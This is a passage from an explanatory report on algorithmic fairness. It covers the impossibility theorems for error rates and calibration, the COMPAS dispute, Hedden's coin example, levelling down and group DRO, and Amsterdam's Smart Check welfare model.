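The choice of share can decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose a second system gives 10 people in 100 a risk of 6% and the other 90 a risk of 0.45%, so its average is also about 1%. Its CVaR is 6% for both the worst-off 5% and the worst-off 10%, compared with 9.2% and 5.6% for the original system. The second system therefore looks better when the share is 5% and worse when it is 10%. A developer who chose the share after seeing the results could favour either system.

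In *SHARP*, the ranking of models hardly changed when Abhishek and colleagues used the worst 2.5% or 10% of prompts instead of 5%, but other comparisons may be less stable. An evaluator can report CVaR for a range of shares, or use a weighted average of several, as Li and colleagues suggest. If a tolerance depends on a single share, that share should be chosen before the test, based on the smallest group the tolerance is meant to protect. Smaller groups can still fare much worse than the reported figure, as the two people at 20% do when the worst-off 5% average 9.2%.

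## Can error rates be equal for everyone, and is a gap in itself unfair?

A model's error rates will nearly always differ somewhat between two groups, such as men and women. One response is to require equal rates. But if the predicted condition is more common in one group, equal error rates will generally make the model's flags less reliable in the other. Philosophers also disagree about whether a gap in error rates is unfair at all.

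### How the rates constrain each other

A system's *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that precision, the base rate and the two error rates depend on each other, so that any three of them generally determine the fourth. The formula follows from counting the people in a group of size N with base rate p:

1. The group contains p × N people with the condition. The system correctly flags p × N × (1 − false negative rate) of them.
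2. For every correct flag, there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiplying this by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives.
3. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × N people without the condition gives the false positive rate.

The result is

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose that a system has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 2,000 people:

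| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 700 | 280 |
| Wrong flags | 175 | 70 |
| People without the condition | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | about 4.4% |

A healthy person in the 50% group is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in the other group, although flags are equally reliable in both groups and the system misses the same share of sick people in each.

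A developer can remove this gap in false positive rates only by creating one in precision or false negative rates. If the 20% group's false positive rate rises to 17.5% and its false negative rate stays the same, the group receives 280 wrong flags and 280 correct ones, so its precision falls to 50%. If instead the 50% group's false positive rate falls to 4.4% and its precision stays the same, the system flags so few people in that group that it misses 82.5% of those with the condition.

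The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the system never raises a false alarm, because both false positive rates are then zero. Idemia's face-matching software made no errors on the laboratory's good photos, so the conflict did not arise there.

### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. They consider three conditions:

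- The scores are calibrated within groups, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out positive in each group.
- People without the condition have the same average score in every group.
- People with the condition have the same average score in every group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The reason, as *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains, is that calibrated scores in a group must average out to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people without the condition and y the average score of people with it, in both groups. Then

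(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently p(1 + x − y) = x

If prediction is perfect, x is 0 and y is 1, and any base rate satisfies the equation. Otherwise only one base rate does, so both groups must have the same one.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold even approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a human judge would not avoid it.

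It does not, however, rule out equal error rates. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* points out that calibrated scores can still lead to equal false positive and false negative rates once a threshold turns them into decisions. In this invented example, a system with perfectly accurate scores flags everyone whose risk is above 40%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
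| People above the threshold | 500 at 80% risk | 320 at 50% risk |
| People below the threshold | 500 at 20% risk | 680 at about 5.9% risk |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

Groups rarely have the same distribution of risk, but a developer can equalise error rates by using a different threshold for each group and, if necessary, making some decisions at random. Either way, the flags will be more reliable in one group than in the other.

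### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of being arrested again. Courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the ratings of people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. It counted ratings of 5 or more as high risk and concluded that the tool was biased against Black people, although race is not one of its inputs.

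The table uses counts from Chouldechova and from Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*. The precision figures are calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated high risk among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| Rated low risk among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
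| Rearrested among those rated high risk (precision) | about 63% | about 59% |

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both races. Other researchers added that each score from 1 to 10 corresponded to about the same rearrest rate for both races. Chouldechova confirmed both points using the records of 6,150 defendants. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which had to be equal.

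If precision and the false negative rate had been the same for both races, the difference in base rates would still have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of rearrested defendants who were Black than of those who were white. Some critics thought ProPublica had set its cutoff for high risk too low, but Chouldechova found that a large gap remained at the higher cutoff they preferred.

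She also shows how such a gap can affect punishment. If a high rating added 12 months to a sentence, then among people who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants (12 × the 21.4-point gap). If a high rating led to help with housing or work instead, the same false positives would give Black defendants extra support.

### Infra-marginality

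In the earlier example of people at 2% and 20% risk, a single threshold gave two groups different error rates because their risks were spread differently. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Marginal cases, those close to the threshold, show what standard the decision-maker applies, but error rates combine them with cases far from it.

The problem also affects a common test for discrimination by police, which compares how often searches of different groups find something illegal. Suppose officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying drugs. If the searched drivers in group A all have a 15% chance and those in group B all have a 40% chance, searches find drugs 15% of the time for A and 40% for B. Officers apply the same standard to both groups, but the lower rate for A makes it look as if they need less evidence to search A.

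The test can also fail to detect real discrimination. If officers search 100 drivers from B at 40% risk and then lower the standard for B alone, adding 250 drivers at 5% risk, B's success rate falls to 15%. That matches A's rate, so the test shows no discrimination.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a test that jointly estimates each group's threshold and spread of risks. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the simpler outcome test misleading in practice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that differences in error rates reflect how risk is spread in each group more than the quality of the decisions.

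A group's false positive rate can fall when its members are treated worse. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that police could lower the rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool then rates as low risk. With the COMPAS figures, arresting about 1,640 more harmless Black people would lower the rate for Black defendants to 23.5%, the same as for white defendants, even though the tool would still have wrongly rated the same 805 people as high risk.

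### Hedden's coins

No imperfect system can meet every criterion when base rates differ, so either some unfairness is unavoidable or some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) defends the second view with a thought experiment. Everyone receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A program uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

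Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, these are the results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
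| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The program ignores the rooms and uses the best information anyone could have, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet it violates every one of the eleven statistical criteria he examines except calibration within groups. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict, not because of base rates, which are equal in the two rooms.

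One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it is weak evidence about how often real gaps arise without unfairness. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike the rooms in his example, affects people's circumstances and how others treat them, and that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar spreads of risk than the two rooms do. He also accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. A fair prediction can still contribute to an unjust outcome, in which case the best remedy may be to change how people use the prediction or the conditions that produced the risk.

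The coin example does not show that calibration is required either. Hedden defends calibration by arguing that a given score should be equally strong evidence whatever group a person belongs to. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, replies that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

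### Replies to the coin example

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's labels describe each person's own coin, while most real systems judge people by what happened to others. A car insurer, for example, could set a customer's price from her own driving record or from the accidents of people her age. They argue that using other people's data fails to treat her as an individual, and so is wrong unless something justifies it. A large social benefit might justify it, but only if the harm from errors is shared proportionately among groups. Equal error rates could then be a condition of fairness for most real systems, even though they are not one in Hedden's coin example.

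The argument shows that Hedden's example leaves this possibility open, but not that error rates must be equal. Viganò and colleagues say they do not know which criterion would make the harm proportionate. It is also unclear why equal rates would answer the original complaint. If an insurer wrongs a careful 20-year-old by charging her for other young drivers' accidents, it still wrongs her when it makes the same mistake equally often with 60-year-olds.

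The philosopher Benjamin Eva objects to a weaker form of calibration, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same actual rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. Suppose everyone in two groups has a 40% risk, but a system gives most of group A a score of 0.4 and most of group B a score of 0.8. In both groups, 40% of people with either score turn out positive, so the system passes even though it makes B look much riskier. It would fail Eva's alternative, *base rate tracking*, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for every group.

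This is a good reason to reject the weaker form of calibration, but it does not support equal error rates. Hedden's program satisfies base rate tracking, since the average score in each room is 0.5, the same as the base rate. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that full calibration implies base rate tracking, and that base rate tracking conflicts with equal average scores across groups, both among people with the condition and among people without it, except in the same two cases as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another weaker form of calibration, called *spanning*, that is compatible with equal average scores, but whether fairness requires either is a separate question.

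In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) tries to resolve the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision by comparing only matched members of each group. If the matching succeeds, the matched groups have the same mix of risks and therefore the same base rate, which is one of the exceptions to the theorems. Pfohl and colleagues propose a similar comparison.

Matching gives a better test of whether a system treats similar people alike, but it leaves the distribution of errors unchanged. A healthy member of the higher-risk group is still more likely to get a false alarm than a healthy member of the other group. Matching also requires similar people in both groups. In Hedden's example, no coin label appears in both rooms, so matching people by their coins is impossible.

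### Is a gap unfair, or only a warning?

Long argues that false positive rates are not a measure of fairness at all. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course, in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. When the teacher gives a B, it is right 80% of the time in both sections:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
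| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long accepts that Filbert has a legitimate complaint about the mistake, but not that his section was treated unfairly. The teacher used the same standard throughout, so moving Filbert's paper to section 1 would not have changed its grade.

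Long thinks fairness depends on calibrated scores and on a threshold that properly weighs the harm from each kind of error. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and everyone with that score were jailed, the Black defendants among them would be twice as likely to be jailed needlessly. Thresholds may differ between groups if an error harms one group more, and Long thinks pre-trial detention may well do more damage to Black defendants and their communities. But equalising false positive rates requires different thresholds simply because base rates differ, whether or not the harms do. If a high score brought people cash instead of jail, equalising the rates would mean setting a higher bar for Black defendants to receive the money.

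The argument is most convincing when group membership doesn't affect the evidence. Filbert's paper would be the same in either section, but a Black defendant's record might have been shorter had he been white, if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. His race may then still have affected his score, even though the tool was never given it. Long agrees that arrest records can be deeply biased, but regards this as a separate problem from unequal false positive rates.

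In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that error rates can help reveal that problem. She says precision is about what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do, which also depends on how bad each error would be. A doctor may treat a baby for rabies after a bat gets into the house, even though the baby almost certainly isn't infected, because missing a real case would be fatal. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In the COMPAS data, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the tool appears to treat needless detention as less serious when the defendant is Black.

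Hellman acknowledges that this can be misleading, because the ratio also depends on whom the police arrest. She still considers unequal ratios evidence of possible unfairness, especially for groups that have suffered discrimination, and gives two reasons to investigate. First, the data may be wrong. COMPAS predicts arrests, not crimes, so if police catch a larger share of Black offenders, the recorded base rates exaggerate the difference between the races. Second, accurate data may reflect an earlier injustice. If bad schools led many Black students to leave early, and leaving early predicts rearrest, a tool that uses education causes people to be treated more harshly now because they were mistreated before.

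Long and Hellman agree that unequal error rates do not by themselves make a system unfair. Hellman argues persuasively that they should be treated as a warning, but the warning can appear when a system is fair and be absent when it is unfair. Her ratio of false positives to false negatives is 3 in Hedden's room A and 1 in room B, although the program is fair. The algorithm that used medical costs to judge patients' needs predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, yet it gave sick Black patients too little help.

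The disagreement is partly about who should count as alike. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of traits such as race. If a person's estimated risk justifies detention, people with the same risk should have the same prospects, and a single threshold with accurate scores achieves this. If only what someone would actually do can justify detention, everyone who would not reoffend should have the same prospects, which requires equal false positive rates. The choice may reasonably differ between uses. A doctor offering a blood test can only act on risk, while a court imposing punishment is supposed to respond to what the person did.

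Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that criteria such as equal error rates settle much about fairness, because an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. The COMPAS false positive rate, for example, is based on who received a high rating, not on whom judges detained because of it.

### Caps and equal rates

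An error tolerance for groups can set a cap, such as "no group's false positive rate may exceed 20%", or require equal rates across groups. These two rules address different complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones. Someone with a 30% risk of a false alarm can object that this is too high without knowing anyone else's risk, and a cap addresses that objection. Requiring equal rates addresses the comparative complaint that their risk is higher than someone else's.

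The impossibility results rule out only some combinations of equal rates:

| Requirement when base rates differ | Can an imperfect system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Yes |
| Equal false positive and false negative rates | Yes, if precision may differ |
| Equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision | Only if it raises no false alarms |
| Calibration within groups, and equal average scores for people with the condition and for people without it | No |
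| A cap on each group's false positive and false negative rates | Yes, if its predictions are accurate enough |

In the first worked example, false positive rates of 17.5% and 4.4% both meet a 20% cap. But a cap can be impossible to meet if the available information is poor. Hedden's program meets a 30% cap on both error rates in room A, but no method could meet it in room B, because any change that lowers one rate below 40% raises the other above it. Failing the cap would not make the program unfair to room B, but it would be a reason not to use the program for decisions where a 40% error rate does serious harm.

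A developer can also equalise rates by raising the lower one, known as levelling down, whereas a cap gives no reason to do that.

Which rate to cap depends on whom the tolerance is meant to protect. A cap on the false positive rate protects people without the condition, while a minimum precision ensures that most people the system flags have it. Setting the same minimum precision for every group allows very different false positive rates when their base rates differ. If the false negative rate is 30%, a minimum precision of 80% allows a false positive rate of up to 17.5% in a group with a 50% base rate, but only about 0.18% in a group with a 1% base rate.

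A cap on an error rate should also specify who counts in the denominator. Otherwise, an organisation can meet the cap by screening more people who were never likely to be flagged. An error budget that limits the number of wrongly flagged people is harder to manipulate this way.

When every group's error rate is under the cap but a large gap remains between groups, the developer should investigate the gap before changing any threshold. If the scores are calibrated within each group and the recorded outcome measures the right thing, the gap alone is a weak reason to set different thresholds. Evidence that the same error does more harm in one group would be a stronger reason, and could also justify a lower cap for that group.

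## What does narrowing a gap cost, and who pays?

When a system serves one group worse than another, its developer can narrow the gap by improving the system for the worse-served group, moving thresholds, or making the system worse for the better-served group.

More data, a corrected label or a follow-up question can reduce errors for the worse-served group without harming anyone else. The developer spends money and time on these fixes.

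When a developer moves a threshold, the change may also harm the people it is meant to help. If a hospital misses too many cancers in one group and lowers that group's threshold, that group gets more needless scans. The change can also disadvantage others, as when British police raised their face-matching threshold and lost leads. If a program has a fixed number of places, every extra place for one group comes from another.

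Making the better-served group worse off helps nobody, but common software does it routinely.

### When a gap can close for free

Imagine a chart on which each point is a model that the developer could build. Group A's error rate runs along the horizontal axis and group B's up the vertical axis, so points closer to the bottom left are better. A model is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other available model is better for one group without being worse for the other. A diagonal line marks the models with equal error rates. In this invented example, A has 80% of the people and B has 20%:

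| Model | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10% | 24% | 12.8% | 14 points |
| P | 8% | 20% | 10.4% | 12 points |
| Q | 10% | 16% | 11.2% | 6 points |
| R | 12% | 14% | 12.4% | 2 points |
| S | 14% | 14% | 14% | none |

The current model is not on the frontier, so the developer can lower at least one group's error rate without raising the other's. Switching to P helps both groups, and switching to Q cuts B's error rate by a third without affecting A.

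P, Q and R are on the frontier, where B's errors can fall only if A's rise. For every 1,000 people, moving from P to Q reduces B's errors by 8 and increases A's by 16. Moving from Q to R increases A's errors by another 16 but reduces B's by only 4. The frontier ends at R, before it reaches the diagonal. Moving from R to S increases A's errors by 16 without reducing B's, which is levelling down.

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) works out when groups' interests conflict, assuming unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. If group membership adds no information about a person's outcome beyond the model's inputs, the same predictions are best for everyone, and the frontier of trade-offs between groups shrinks to a single point. The frontier also shrinks towards a point if the inputs identify each person's group, because one model can then make the best predictions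 for each group.

The conflict arises when people from different groups have the same model inputs but different risks. In the diabetes model that left out race, for example, raising a score would have made it more accurate for Asian patients and less accurate for White patients. Adding race to the inputs removed the conflict.

Even when the groups' interests do not conflict, a gap can remain because one group's cases are harder to predict, as with the coins in Hedden's room B. Only better information can then close the gap without levelling down.

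### The levelling-down objection

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that standard methods for making models fairer often level down, meaning they narrow gaps by making the better-off group worse off. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developer first reclassifies some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those the system is least certain about. This catches more cancers but also produces more false alarms, and eventually the developer decides that any more would be unacceptable.

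If a gap remains, the developer can still close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk. The two groups' figures then match, but doctors miss more cancers in white patients and no Black patient is better off.

Fairness software can lower the better-served group's results because developers usually ask for the most accurate model that has equal rates. Changing the prediction for an uncertain case reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to equalize rates is to change uncertain cases in both groups, in opposite directions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the user guides of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed gaps partly by lowering the better-served group's results. Fairness reports often give only the size of the gap, so readers cannot see whose results got worse.

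Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether that loss was necessary, using census data in which men received favourable predictions more often than women. The standard method raised women's rate and lowered men's. A method that only required a minimum rate for each group raised women's rate to the same level without changing men's, so the men's loss had not helped the women. This minimum works like the caps on error rates discussed above. It left a larger gap than the standard method did, and closing the gap entirely this way reduced accuracy more.

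This argument works best when one person's correct result takes nothing from anyone else. Finding a man's cancer does not prevent a doctor from finding a woman's. But if a hospital has only 500 scanning appointments, giving more to one group means giving fewer to the other, so the second group's loss does help the first.

Philosophers have long made the same objection to the view that equality is good in itself. If equality is always an improvement, making everyone equally badly off is better in at least one respect, even though it is better for nobody. Strict egalitarians accept this. Most egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can agree that something improves when a gap closes and still reject levelling down because the harm outweighs that improvement.

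Another egalitarian reply is that a temporary loss can pressure powerful people into helping the worse-off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Benton County, Oregon, which suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause. But when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which preserved the separation the order was meant to end.

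A developer could similarly refuse to release an accurate model until it works well for everyone. That would pressure the company only if it noticed the loss and could act on it. An algorithm that misses more cancers in white patients without anyone noticing doesn't create that pressure.

### Training for the worst-served group

*Minimax fairness* aims for the lowest possible worst-group error. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, use a definition from Diana and colleagues (2021), which chooses the model h that achieves

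minimum over h of (maximum over groups g of the error rate of h on g)

In the example, R and S both have a worst-group error of 14%, so this rule does not distinguish between them. Martinez and colleagues also require the model to be on the frontier, which rules out S. A developer who still wants equal rates can start from R and worsen A's results. Martinez and colleagues prove that no other model with equal rates can do better for either group.

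To find such a model, a developer can train on a weighted average of the groups' losses and adjust the weights. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), introduced by Sagawa and colleagues in 2020, does this during training. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, set out the procedure:

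1. Give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Measure each group's average loss on a small batch of training cases.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted total of the losses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new batches.

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.2, and η is 1, the weights become about 0.6 and 0.4. If the losses stayed the same for five rounds, the first group's weight would reach 0.88.

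The method does not distinguish between a group whose loss is high because the model fits it poorly and one whose cases are unpredictable. In the second case, the method keeps giving the group more weight, which worsens results for other groups for little benefit. *Minimax regret*, one of several rules compared in *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), avoids this by measuring how far each group is from the best result it could have had. In the table, the best available error rates are 8% for A and 14% for B. Q is only two percentage points worse than that for each group, so minimax regret selects Q. Minimax fairness selects R, and minimising the overall error rate selects P.

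A developer could also use group DRO to train a language model on ratings from people who want different things. Each set of like-minded raters would count as a group, and its loss would measure how poorly the model's answers match its ratings. If one group wants blunt answers and another wants gentle ones, group DRO would give more weight to whichever group has the higher loss, but no single answer can fully satisfy both. If the model were given each user's preference, it could answer them differently, which would remove the conflict in the same way as adding race to the diabetes model.

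On medical data, worst-group training has often failed to help the worst-served group. Zhang and colleagues compared methods for reading chest X-rays and found that none, including group DRO, did better for that group than training on equal numbers of cases from each group. Pfohl and colleagues also found that group DRO did not beat ordinary training at predicting heart disease, once they had adjusted the thresholds to account for inaccurate scores.

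More recent X-ray studies have had mixed results. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) replaced only the final stage of a trained model, which narrowed gaps by sex, age and race while maintaining or improving overall performance. The gaps narrowed most when they also trained the model on additional cases, chosen because its predictions for them were uncertain or because similar cases were rare in its training data. This held for images from a second hospital. But they mainly measured overall performance and the size of the gaps, and good results on both do not guarantee that every group benefited.

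*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six approaches, some of which altered the images to hide patients' age and sex. The approaches did not differ significantly in the spread of results across groups, but they did differ significantly in results for the worst-served group, and one was clearly the worst for it. The best new method did about as well for that group as the original model or balanced data. An evaluator who looked only at the spread would not have known which approach to avoid.

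### Why studies disagree about the cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that narrowing gaps cost almost nothing. They studied four settings in which an organisation could help only a fixed number of cases:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
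- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 US school fundraising projects

The original models found a larger share of the people or properties in need in some groups than in others. In Kansas, this share was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues set a different threshold for each group to equalise the shares, then tested the thresholds on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

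Narrowing a gap can take places from people in need even when precision stays the same. Suppose a programme has 500 places, half of which go to people who need them, and two groups each contain 400 people in need. The original model reaches 150 of them in one group and 100 in the other. After the correction, it reaches 125 in each. Precision is still 50%, but 25 people in need have lost their places to 25 in the other group. That may well be fairer, but the accuracy figures don't show the loss.

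Pfohl and colleagues studied the decision to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, where there is no fixed number of people to treat. They trained a model on US insurance records to predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years, and penalised it for unequal false positive and false negative rates across groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex. They then measured *net benefit*, the good done by treating people minus the harm, at treatment thresholds of 7.5% and 20% from medical guidelines.

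A weak penalty had little effect on net benefit. A strong one made the error rates nearly equal but reduced net benefit for every racial and ethnic group, mainly because it pushed everyone's score towards the average risk. Moving the thresholds to compensate restored most of the lost benefit but also brought the gaps back.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in chest X-rays. Their methods equalised both error rates only when the penalty was strong enough to worsen performance for all groups. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues closed some large gaps without lowering the overall AUC (*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, 2023). In one case, the rate at which ordinary models missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Group DRO and another method produced models that closed this gap.

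| | What the researchers equalised | How | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodolfa and colleagues | False negative rate, with a fixed number of places | Separate thresholds | Precision changed by at most one point |
| Pfohl and colleagues | Both error rates | Penalty in training | Lower net benefit for all groups if the penalty was strong |
| Zhang and colleagues | Both error rates | Penalty in training | Worse performance for all groups |
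| Yang and colleagues | One error rate | Several training methods | Similar AUC, but less equal calibration in some tasks |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team equalised and what it counted as a cost. Equalising one error rate is easier than equalising two, because the other can still vary. AUC measures only ranking, so it can stay the same while the scores become less accurate as probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that, among their models for judging whether an X-ray was free of disease, the fairer ones had larger gaps in calibration between groups. The impossibility results in the previous section make such a conflict likely.

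The benefit lost by narrowing a gap also depends on the starting threshold. If doctors already treat exactly those patients who can expect to benefit, moving the threshold for any group means treating some people who can't expect to benefit or leaving out some who can. But a programme with too few places already turns away people who would benefit. Those just above and just below its cutoff may have similar needs, in which case swapping some of them changes the total benefit very little.

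*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) argues that a hospital without a limit on capacity can use the best model for each group and so achieve the highest benefit both overall and for the worst-off group. With a limit, it may have to choose between the two.

Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that narrowing a gap would reduce precision more in programmes with more places, where the cutoff falls among people with lower scores, or where a model predicts much less accurately for one group. In Kansas, however, precision stayed about the same for every number of places they tried.

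The medical results also depend on accurate records. Pfohl and colleagues assume that any errors in recorded outcomes do not differ between groups. If doctors miss more heart disease in one group, a model that appears to maximise benefit may undertreat that group, and a correction that appears to reduce benefit could help it. Zhang and colleagues had reason to doubt their labels, because the software that extracted them from radiologists' reports had proved inaccurate at identifying disease-free X-rays.

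A correction may also stop working when a model is used at a new hospital. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, the models with smaller gaps on the original hospital's data tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. One model trained on images from Stanford misclassified sick men and women as healthy about equally often. On images from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men.

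### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had a similar experience with Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more incorrect applications among those it did investigate, and avoid bias. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes how the city hired consultants, tested for bias and sought advice from a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project.

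The model scored each application using 15 pieces of information, which did not include gender or ethnic background. Staff then investigated applications with high scores. They could demand bank statements, call applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so even an investigation that found nothing could be distressing.

The city first tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as follows:

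| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. By the measure in the last row, the model was less reliable when it flagged Dutch applicants.

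To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants were then wrongly flagged at almost the same rate.

Full-time parents who needed no investigation were already more likely to be flagged than other applicants who needed none. The city's correction, which targeted only biases by nationality, widened this gap.

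From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, but it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

Part of the explanation is that the model flagged too many applicants because the city had trained it on past investigations. The city had labelled more than half of those as justified, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold could have fixed the over-flagging, but not necessarily the new gaps. Lighthouse Reports could not establish why those gaps appeared or whether the correction caused them. The city ran the journalists' tests itself for privacy reasons and could not exactly reproduce some of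 its earlier results.

In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot, and it ended the whole project in autumn 2024. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) asks whether such programs can ever be fair. In the city's earlier comparison, caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants apparently more often than non-Dutch ones, the same pattern as in the pilot.

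## When may fewer errors in total justify more errors for a few?

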